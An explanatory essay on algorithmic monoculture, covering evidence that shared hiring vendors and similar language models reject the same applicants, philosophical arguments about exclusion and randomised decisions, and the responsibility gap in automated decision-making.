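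Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), a theoretical paper, describes the danger that an applicant who happens to score badly on one algorithm may have nowhere else to go if all employers or lenders use it.

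Monoculture may cause homogenisation, the unusual similarity of decisions made by different employers, banks or courts. Systemic rejection is the harm a person suffers when every employer or lender they apply to turns them down.

Any of these can occur without the others. Two employers might use the same model for jobs so different that nobody applies to both. A hundred employers with unrelated software will reject many of the same people if they all require a degree. And if employers reject most applicants, some people will be rejected everywhere by chance. Counting the people rejected everywhere therefore can't show on its own that a shared algorithm is to blame. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) even casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes systemic rejection more likely. Whether similar decisions are harmful is a separate question.

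### What decision-makers can share

Decisions become most alike when employers share a model. An applicant then gets the same score from each employer, and the same result if the employers also use the same threshold.

Employers can also share a vendor that builds each of them a separate model. These models may still be similar because the vendor uses the same methods and often some of the same data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. Bommasani and colleagues report that the vendor HireVue alone supplied algorithms to more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies in May 2023, as well as to eight of the ten biggest federal agencies.

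Models from different vendors can learn the same patterns if trained on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on datasets used to study algorithmic fairness. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted.

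Finally, different models may receive the same information about an applicant. A mistake in Schufa's credit records, for example, could count against someone at several German banks, even if each bank had written its own rules.

### Comparing rejections with what chance would produce

To measure homogenisation, researchers compare how many people every decision-maker rejects with how many they would reject if their decisions were independent. Suppose that three employers each reject 41.8% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the decisions are independent, the share of people rejected by all three is

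0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 7.3%

If all three use the same model and threshold, they reject the same people, so the share is 41.8%. A figure between the two suggests the decisions are partly alike.

The rejection rates need not be equal. If three employers reject 20%, 40% and 60% of applicants, all three would reject the same 4.8% of applicants by chance (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6). When people apply to different jobs, researchers do this calculation for each person's set of jobs and average the results.

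*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined eleven datasets of images, speech and text, with three commercial systems for each type. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison with real job applications. Pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments discussed earlier, gave them records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers counted these as rejections because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications and hiring managers were unlikely to look at the ones pymetrics had not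 recommended. The researchers did not know what the employers decided.

About 84% of the applicants applied only once, which leaves roughly 534,000 who could have been rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied four times, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Among those who applied ten times, 4% received no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% on the same assumption. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share was higher for every number of applications.

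The result for ten applications comes from only 522 people, of whom about 21 received no recommendation. The result for four applications is more reliable, because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom received none.

The researchers also asked whether rejected applicants could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful of them got recommendations from 52 models.

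Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had faced. These sets averaged 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 that people had actually faced. When the researchers drew models at random from each person's set, it took 25 for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%. It would have taken ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so a person would need to apply even more widely to be confident of an interview.

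### Racial disparities that disappear in the total

The same study examined whether pymetrics's recommendations had an adverse impact on racial groups. Under American guidelines, adverse impact usually means that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and that the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was about 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the combined figures show no adverse impact.

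The results for individual positions were different. The researchers tested positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the number of positions tested. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of these positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

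Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, explains how a total can hide such differences. If software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out in the total. This matters most for large vendors, because they can combine data from many employers. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and its guidance appears to allow vendors to combine their data this way.

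The summary also claims that AI hiring tools increase racial bias, but the study does not show this because it did not compare the recommendations with how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

### Whether the shared vendor is the cause

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reliance on a single vendor produces homogeneous outcomes. The clearest evidence comes from 42 models that pymetrics used for more than one employer. Anyone who applied for two jobs that used the same model received the same score for both, so rejection from one guaranteed rejection from the other. However, very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, so these shared models explain little of the overall result.

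One possible cause of the rest of the excess is that applicants differ in ways that matter to most employers. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 63.6% chance. The average is still 41.8%. Even if employers decide independently, three will all reject about 13% of applicants, instead of 7.3%. Four will all reject about 8%, not far below the 10% that pymetrics rejected. These numbers are invented, but they show that differences between applicants could account for much of the excess. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this affects their finding on homogenisation.

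People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who submit many applications are more likely to have already been rejected. This could make repeated rejection look more common than independence predicts, even if the decisions were independent. The simulation avoids this problem by adding equal numbers of applications for randomly chosen people. The excess of repeated rejections still appeared, so stopping after finding a job cannot be the whole explanation. But the simulation does not rule out lasting differences between applicants as a cause.

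The researchers checked their baseline against a study by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The results were close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. For example, among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with an expected 57.7%. Stanford HAI takes the contrast with pymetrics as a sign that applicants may be more likely to be shut out as one vendor comes to dominate an industry.

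The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, while these fictitious ones differed mainly in characteristics such as race, gender and age. Without lasting differences in quality, we would expect roughly independent results from almost any group of employers that did not discriminate heavily, so the study cannot show how often separate employers would have rejected the same real people. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms too, though no one knows which.

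A better test would have several vendors, or several recruiters, assess the same real applicants. If two pymetrics models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with another vendor's model for a similar job, their shared vendor would probably be the reason.

Pymetrics's own records might also show how much the shared inputs matter. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad day could lower someone's scores for almost a year. Researchers could compare decisions on applications that used the same game results with decisions on applications from people who had played again. If the decisions were much less alike after people replayed the games, reusing the results would be part of the problem.

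### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers might hope to avoid these problems by using language models, the technology behind chatbots, from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another.

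When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, which had more choices per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although their developers had announced no connection between them. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing predicts.

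Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern has continued, today's models are more alike than those in the study, the newest of which seem to date from late 2024.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 models and 60 real résumés. Each employer had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. The table shows how many people would get no interview from any of 20 employers. The first and last figures are calculated, and the middle one comes from the simulation.

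| How the employers rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

Using different models prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still leaves far more than independent decisions would. Some of the remaining exclusion may be justified, because the employers were all hiring for the same job and some applicants were poor candidates for it.

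Employers may get some variety in other ways. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that the models were similar, but that changing the instructions produced some diversity. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, and could use them to make decisions less alike. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that doing so may not reduce homogenisation.

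### Agreement about merit and agreement about age

Two models may reject the same applicant because both recognise a weak application or because they share a prejudice. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate these causes. They tested ten language models from different developers, each before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The models repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, and left the rest of the profile the same.

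A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from agreement unrelated to race, gender or age. After post-training, the models' choices also depended more on candidates' skills, degrees and previous jobs, so the models were probably agreeing more about who was better qualified.

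But post-training also reduced older candidates' chance of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models changed in this direction. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

These exclusion rates do not measure how many people would fail to find a job. All ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, and each model had to reject one of the two. Half of all candidates would have counted as excluded if the models had agreed completely, and about 1% if each model had decided by coin toss. A real applicant faces different rivals at each employer and may beat some of them. The profiles were also much less detailed than real résumés.

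### How the choice of baseline changes the result

All of these findings depend on how much agreement we should expect from models that share nothing. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that there is no neutral answer. Their paper re-examines data from the study of correlated errors, which Garg also worked on.

Suppose that two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard ones right. Each model's overall accuracy is still 80%, but their results now match on 76% of questions, even if they are independent on the hard ones. A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points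 for monoculture.

When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement between language models became much smaller. For some pairs, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have similar designs and training data, almost no excess agreement remained. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The same happened with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Jo and colleagues also prove mathematically that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

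Jo and colleagues recommend comparing a diverse set of models under several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences. In the larger of their two collections of language models, the models fell into two clusters that reflected who had developed them rather than which subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that some monoculture is present in that collection, but they could not tell whether it is present in the smaller one.

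Hiring has the same problem, with applicants in place of questions. The pymetrics baseline accounts for how strict each position is but not for how strong each applicant is. Researchers could add an estimate of each applicant's strength, but if it came from pymetrics's own scores, anyone all the models undervalued would look weak. They need evidence from outside the vendor, such as job performance. That evidence does not exist for people every employer rejected, which is the selective labels problem again.

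### Lending and courts

*Algorithmic Pluralism* claims that monocultures are increasingly common in lending and criminal justice. Neither field seems to have measurements comparable to the pymetrics study, so the evidence shows that lenders and courts share algorithms or data, but not how much more alike their decisions have become.

Lenders do share algorithms. The companies in the Credit2B experiment all relied on one neural network, just as many German banks rely on Schufa. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* quotes a claim by Citron and Pasquale that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Their claim concerns many loans going bad at once, which is a different problem from many lenders refusing the same person.

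To measure systemic rejection in lending, researchers would need records of the same people's applications to several lenders, including the refusals. They would also have to account for differences in people's ability to repay, because someone with no income will probably be refused by every bank, whatever software the banks use.

Unlike people applying to several employers or lenders, a defendant cannot take the same case to several judges and hope that one is lenient. A shared risk score could still make different judges treat similar defendants more alike. The Utah judges' shift towards the PSA pretrial risk score probably made their decisions somewhat more alike, but agreement with a score does not directly measure agreement between judges. Where courts use COMPAS at several stages of a case, an error in the criminal record that raises the first score can also raise later ones unless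 someone corrects it.

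## Whether reliance on one algorithm is harmful

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually apply to another. The best-known objection to algorithmic monoculture is that it removes this option. Other objections concern the quality of decisions, since employers who share an algorithm may hire worse people than they would have if they had chosen separately.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman set out the exclusion argument in 2022. Its steps are:

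1. Every selection algorithm rejects some qualified people. Some of these errors come from accidents in the training data, such as a college whose few graduates in the data happened to be poor employees.
2. One employer who makes such an error does not wrong the applicant. Employers don't owe it to applicants to be good at choosing staff, provided that they don't discriminate or break a promise.
3. Employers who use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, make the same errors about the same people.
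4. Exclusion from most jobs or loans severely limits a person's life, and a harm this serious needs a justification.
5. An accident in the data cannot justify it. Even a pattern that really does help employers may not be enough, because it serves only the employers' interests.

On this view, the wrong lies in the errors being uniform, so it can occur even if the algorithm treats men and women, or different racial groups, equally well. Creel contrasts such errors with human mistakes, which usually vary between decision-makers (abstract for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar*, 2025).

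Creel has since based the argument on contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan describe this version in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Creel considers software that screens out some applications and passes the rest to a recruiter, and she counts a person as having had a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. People whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce the exclusion and not just move it to other people.

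### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not leave more people without work. If two firms share a ranking and one hires the top candidate, the other hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people are without work whether firms use one algorithm or many.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. The candidates can be ranked in six ways. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job only when C is last, as in two of the six rankings.

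If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. The firm that hires first rejects C in the four of its six possible rankings that put A or B on top. One rival then remains, and the second firm prefers that rival to C in three of its six possible rankings. C is therefore not hired in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs. If all rankings are equally likely, C has a one in three chance of not being hired, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones.

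The same reasoning applies to groups. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm excludes a whole group if it ranks every member in the bottom ten. If 90 firms each use a separate algorithm, the group can be excluded without every algorithm ranking its members that low, because a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still go without a job if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is riskier for a group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a group, while using separate ones might not.

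Interviews differ from jobs because several employers can interview the same person. Suppose ten employers each interview 20 of the same 100 applicants and hire one. If the employers share a ranking, the same 20 people get all the interviews and 80 get none. If they use ten independent rankings, about 11 people get none (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%). Ten people get jobs either way, if every employer fills its post.

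By Creel's own test, her argument therefore fails when applied to jobs, because separate algorithms only change who goes without one. It succeeds when applied to consideration by a human, which more people receive under separate algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such consideration is worth much. They accept that an interview can bring practice or confidence, but say that a candidate who isn't hired usually gains little from it. They also reject Creel's definition of a chance, because a team that misses the play-offs still had a chance of the title when the season began.

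The sports comparison is less convincing when an applicant's result carries over from one employer to the next, as pymetrics's game results did. But a low score does not necessarily rule out human consideration. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18–31% of the time.

Employers may also fail to fill their posts when they all pursue the same candidates. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, model this congestion and find that results can be much better if firms take their competitors into account instead of simply following the shared ranking.

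### The same people year after year

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, unemployment can be spread across many people or fall on the same person every time. Ten people who are each unemployed for one year in ten are probably better off, taken together, than nine who always work and one who never does. A shared algorithm would produce the second pattern if it always ranked the same person last.

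Hedden and Raghavan answer the worry that a single algorithm will keep excluding the same person by arguing that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings will change. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. A and C get the jobs, and if both rankings reverse the next year, B is still not hired.

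Their example proves that separate algorithms don't guarantee turnover. Separate algorithms may still produce more turnover than a shared one, depending on how quickly the shared one corrects a mistake about someone. An algorithm that relies on recent job performance gets no new evidence about a person nobody hired.

### Loans and release from custody

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money and borrowers can take on a limited amount of debt. The Credit2B experiment provides some support for this. When companies gained more discretion over credit limits, they moved credit between customers without raising the total.

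But many lenders approve everyone who scores above a threshold, and a bank that refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. Suppose that everyone applies to the same three banks, and that each bank refuses 20% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of the people who would not.

| | Shared algorithm | Three independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but every bank refuses | 20% | 0.8% |
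| Would not repay, but some bank approves | 20% | 48.8% |

If banks have enough money, a shared algorithm leaves more good borrowers without credit than independent algorithms would, so the exclusion argument is stronger for lending than for hiring. But a shared algorithm also leaves more bad borrowers without credit, and the argument doesn't account for the extra defaults that independent algorithms would allow. Banks might respond to those defaults by raising their thresholds, which would bring back some of the exclusion.

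The number of people who can be released from custody is not fixed, so when the PSA score led the Utah judges to release more people, nobody else had to stay in jail as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work because its structure is so different.

A defendant can't take a case from judge to judge, so the number of independent algorithms doesn't affect the chance of release at a single hearing. The number matters when the same person faces several decisions. If 1,000 people each face three decisions, with a 10% chance each time of a wrongly unfavourable score, there will be about 300 errors in total whether or not the decisions share an algorithm. If they share one that repeats its errors, about 100 people will get a wrong score all three times. If the errors are independent, about 271 people will get at least one wrong score, but only about one person will get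 three.

Spreading the errors across more people is better if a third wrong decision about the same person does more damage than the first. This may happen if each one makes it harder to keep a job or a home. If every error does equal damage, the two systems do the same total harm, and the case for diversity depends on whether it is unfair for a few people to bear all of it.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

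Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* concerns the quality of the people firms hire, whereas the exclusion argument concerns the people who miss out. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiters, who rank the candidates independently of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

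Here is an example with invented numbers. One of three candidates is outstanding, the other two are equally ordinary, and a firm benefits only from hiring the outstanding one. The algorithm is slightly more accurate than either firm's recruiters:

| Where the outstanding candidate is ranked | Recruiters | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |

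If both firms rely on recruiters, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding candidate 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the two ordinary candidates, and the second firm chooses between her and the other. The second firm's recruiters prefer her 65% of the time, because they do so whenever they rank her first and half of the times they rank her second. One of the firms therefore hires her in 50% + (50% × 65%) = 82.5% of cases.

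If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever the algorithm ranks her first or second, which is only 80% of the time. The firm that hires second takes the next candidate on the same list, so it adds no new assessment.

Each firm would still choose the algorithm. The next table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

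| | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both adopt it, each has a 40.0% chance, down from the 41.3% they had with recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different people at the top, the top person in either ranking is better on average than the person ranked second in it. The second is that a firm that hires second is better off if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, since that competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

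The first condition implies, oddly, that a committee hiring two people should rank the candidates, hire the top one, and rank the rest afresh the next day instead of hiring the runner-up. This helps because the committee makes a new set of errors when it ranks again.

The proof shows that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hiring, not that it usually does. In the example, an algorithm that put the outstanding candidate in the top two 90% of the time would make both firms better off. The paradox arises only when the algorithm is good enough for each firm to want it, but not good enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

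### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) puts a limit on the loss for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. Once no firm can do better by changing its own choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would produce.

The proof compares the best possible outcome with the actual one. In the actual outcome, firms that choose earlier may already have hired some of the people other firms hire in the best outcome. If these people account for at least half of the best outcome's value, the actual outcome has at least that much value because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who are still available when those firms choose. Each of those firms could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best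 outcome and, on average, do at least as well as if it hired the same person it hires there. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, but losing half of the possible value would be a serious failure. The loss in the example is much smaller. The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate is 80% when both use the algorithm, and 84% under the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters.

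The guarantee also requires every ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, whatever their positions in the ranking. An algorithm that consistently ranks good candidates from one group below weaker candidates from another violates this condition. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate it, there is no limit on the loss either. The result is therefore least reassuring about biased algorithms, which are critics' main concern.

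### Many employers and many opinions

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg study a large market in which candidates also choose between employers. They look for a stable matching, in which no employer and candidate would both prefer each other to the match they have. When every employer uses a different algorithm, a candidate gets an offer if their highest score clears a cut-off, but a candidate has only one score when all employers use the same algorithm.

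As the number of independent algorithms grows, the chance that employers hire only the best candidates approaches 100%, provided that extreme errors are rare. This is because strong candidates have many chances to score very highly, while weak ones would need an extreme error in their favour. Hedden and Raghavan explain that if extreme errors are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and in the limit independent algorithms do no better than choosing at random.

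With a shared algorithm in this model, anyone who gets one offer gets them all, so every successful candidate can take their favourite job. Peng and Garg find that applicants are better off overall, though not every individual is. Sending more applications helps less when every employer uses the same score. That removes an advantage for people with the time and money to apply widely, but also a way to recover from one bad score.

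Both hiring models assume that separate employers make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan point out that recruiters share prejudices, for example against foreign accents, and that algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The study of correlated errors found that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Replacing a shared algorithm with several similar ones would therefore bring less benefit than the hiring models suggest.

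### Candidates nobody tries

A shared algorithm can also stop employers from discovering that they have misjudged a group of applicants. Suppose that people with an unfamiliar qualification do well in a job 60% of the time, compared with 50% for everyone else. An algorithm recommends three of them and, if all three fail, never recommends another. The chance that all three fail is 6.4% (0.4³). If every employer uses this algorithm, there is a 6.4% chance that they all abandon a good source of staff. With three separate algorithms that learn only from their own cases, the chance that all three abandon it is about 0.03%.

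Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They prove a general version of it for a choice between two options of unknown quality, where everyone picks whichever has performed better so far. Over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share results are more likely than one group that shares everything to generate enough evidence to identify the better option.

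The problem is limited in hiring because two firms can't employ the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Separate algorithms still led to better hires than a shared one and left fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were.

Relying on one algorithm may be less harmful in practice for several reasons. Large platforms already experiment with options that look second best, and users with different tastes try different things. An algorithm can also raise the scores of candidates whose estimates are uncertain. In a study by Li and colleagues that used a large company's hiring records, an algorithm of this kind selected a more diverse group than algorithms that always chose the candidates with the highest estimates. But an employer that tries an uncertain candidate bears any loss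 itself, while every user of a shared algorithm learns from the result.

### Combining algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan's strongest reply to the objections about information is that a single system can combine many algorithms. Ten employers that each use a different algorithm could instead all use the average of the ten scores. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the typical error to about a third of its size (1/√10 ≈ 0.32).

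They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. The combined algorithm produced the best hires because every decision used all the information. Separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse still. In the simulation of repeated hiring, the combined algorithm again produced better hires than separate algorithms, and it left about as few mistakes about which candidates were best.

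But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining algorithms is practical. If one employer gives a personality test and another searches social media, the combined system needs both, and the second source may add too little to be worth collecting. Including hiring managers' judgements would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which is work the software was meant to save.

They expect competition to help, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks can hire them. This is plausible for a large employer, but a small one that can't afford its own system may have no independent information.

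A vendor could instead try to train several different models on the data it already has. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that this works for some errors. If a model misjudges someone because of a random choice made during training, training it again may correct the error. If the data contain nobody like that person, all the models may misjudge them.

Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a dataset of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the smaller dataset contains no one from the group, retraining on it cannot make up for their absence.

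### Randomising some decisions

Creel and Hellman propose introducing randomness into the decisions. Where a developer has several models that are about equally accurate, the software could pick one at random for each decision. Suppose that one of two such models rejects a qualified applicant and the other accepts her. If five employers all use the model that rejects her, all five will reject her. If each employer's software picks between the two models at random, the probability that all five reject her falls to about 3% (0.5⁵).

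This costs employers almost nothing if the models really are equally accurate. It also does little good if they reject mostly the same people.

Employers could go further and choose some interviewees by lot. Suppose an employer with 100 interview places gives the last ten to people drawn at random from the next 100 in the ranking. If 60% of the people who lose those places would have done well in the job, compared with 40% of the next 100, the employer interviews two fewer good candidates on average. But each of the next 100 has a 10% chance of an interview. If ten employers with the same ranking did this, each of these people would have about a 65% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The employers would also learn how some of the people they normally reject perform, which would help with the selective labels problem.

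The ten people who lose a guaranteed interview are among those made worse off. Whether that is fair depends on what employers owe applicants of unequal merit. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have unequal claims to something, each should have a chance in proportion to their claim. Hedden and Raghavan think it is far from obvious that employers shouldn't simply hire the strongest candidates. Even if Broome is right, they add, more randomness is not always fairer. If the ideal chances for two candidates are 90% and 10%, giving the job outright to the stronger one is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

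Randomisation can also make discrimination harder to detect. Hedden and Raghavan note that outcomes are easier to trace when they depend on a single ranking. An employer that draws lots would need to record each draw so that an auditor could tell bad luck from bias.

A lottery is much harder to justify when courts decide whom to detain. An employer with too few interview places has to turn someone away, but a judge can release every defendant they believe can safely go home. Detaining one of those defendants because of a random draw would seriously harm them for no reason connected with the case.

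## Whether automated decisions leave no one responsible

People wrongly rejected or detained because of software may want someone to answer for the mistake. Whether anyone is responsible, or there is a responsibility gap, depends partly on what "responsible" means.

Suppose Maria, who has kept a charity's accounts for six years, applies for a bookkeeping job. She is well qualified, but the employer's screening software scores her just below the threshold. The vendor trained the model mainly on people who had worked for commercial firms. The head of recruitment has given one recruiter an eight-hour day to confirm the results for 400 applicants, which is 72 seconds each. The recruiter rejects Maria without opening her CV.

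### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

The vendor, the head of recruitment and the recruiter all helped cause Maria's rejection, but causing a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Blame usually requires that the person intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen and avoided it. Van Oosterum's *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a driver who hits the car in front after it brakes for no apparent reason. The driver may be legally responsible without deserving blame.

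A person can also owe an explanation without being to blame. Van Oosterum describes the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to defend their interests. If the employer told Maria that the software had given little weight to charity work, she could reply that the accounts she kept for the charity were much like a company's.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone. Under fault-based liability, Maria would have to show that someone wronged her intentionally or was negligent, meaning they exposed her to a risk they could have foreseen and reasonably avoided. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it was not negligent. Lawmakers may prefer strict liability where they think it is worse to leave victims without compensation than to make a blameless company pay.

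### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In both cases, responsibility goes to whoever had control. When no one had enough control, no one is to blame. For example, no one is to blame if a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it.

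Matthias argues that machines that learn make such cases common. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of learning machines cannot predict or control some of what the machines do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, no one is responsible for those outcomes.

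One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular day. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if the programmers did everything right.

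Matthias argues that human supervision does not solve the problem. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. The same is partly true of Maria's employer, which bought its software because reading 400 applications takes too long.

### What makers and users can foresee

The argument's first step is unclear about what people must foresee. Maria's employer could not have predicted that the software would reject her in particular. But suppose that 200 of the 400 applicants are qualified, and that earlier tests showed the software rejects 5% of qualified people. The employer should expect it to reject about ten qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that it rejects none of the 200 is below 0.01%.

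Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge, because knowing how well lifts usually work doesn't rule out a particular error. But people can be negligent without knowing whom they will hurt. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though the driver could not have known which child it would be.

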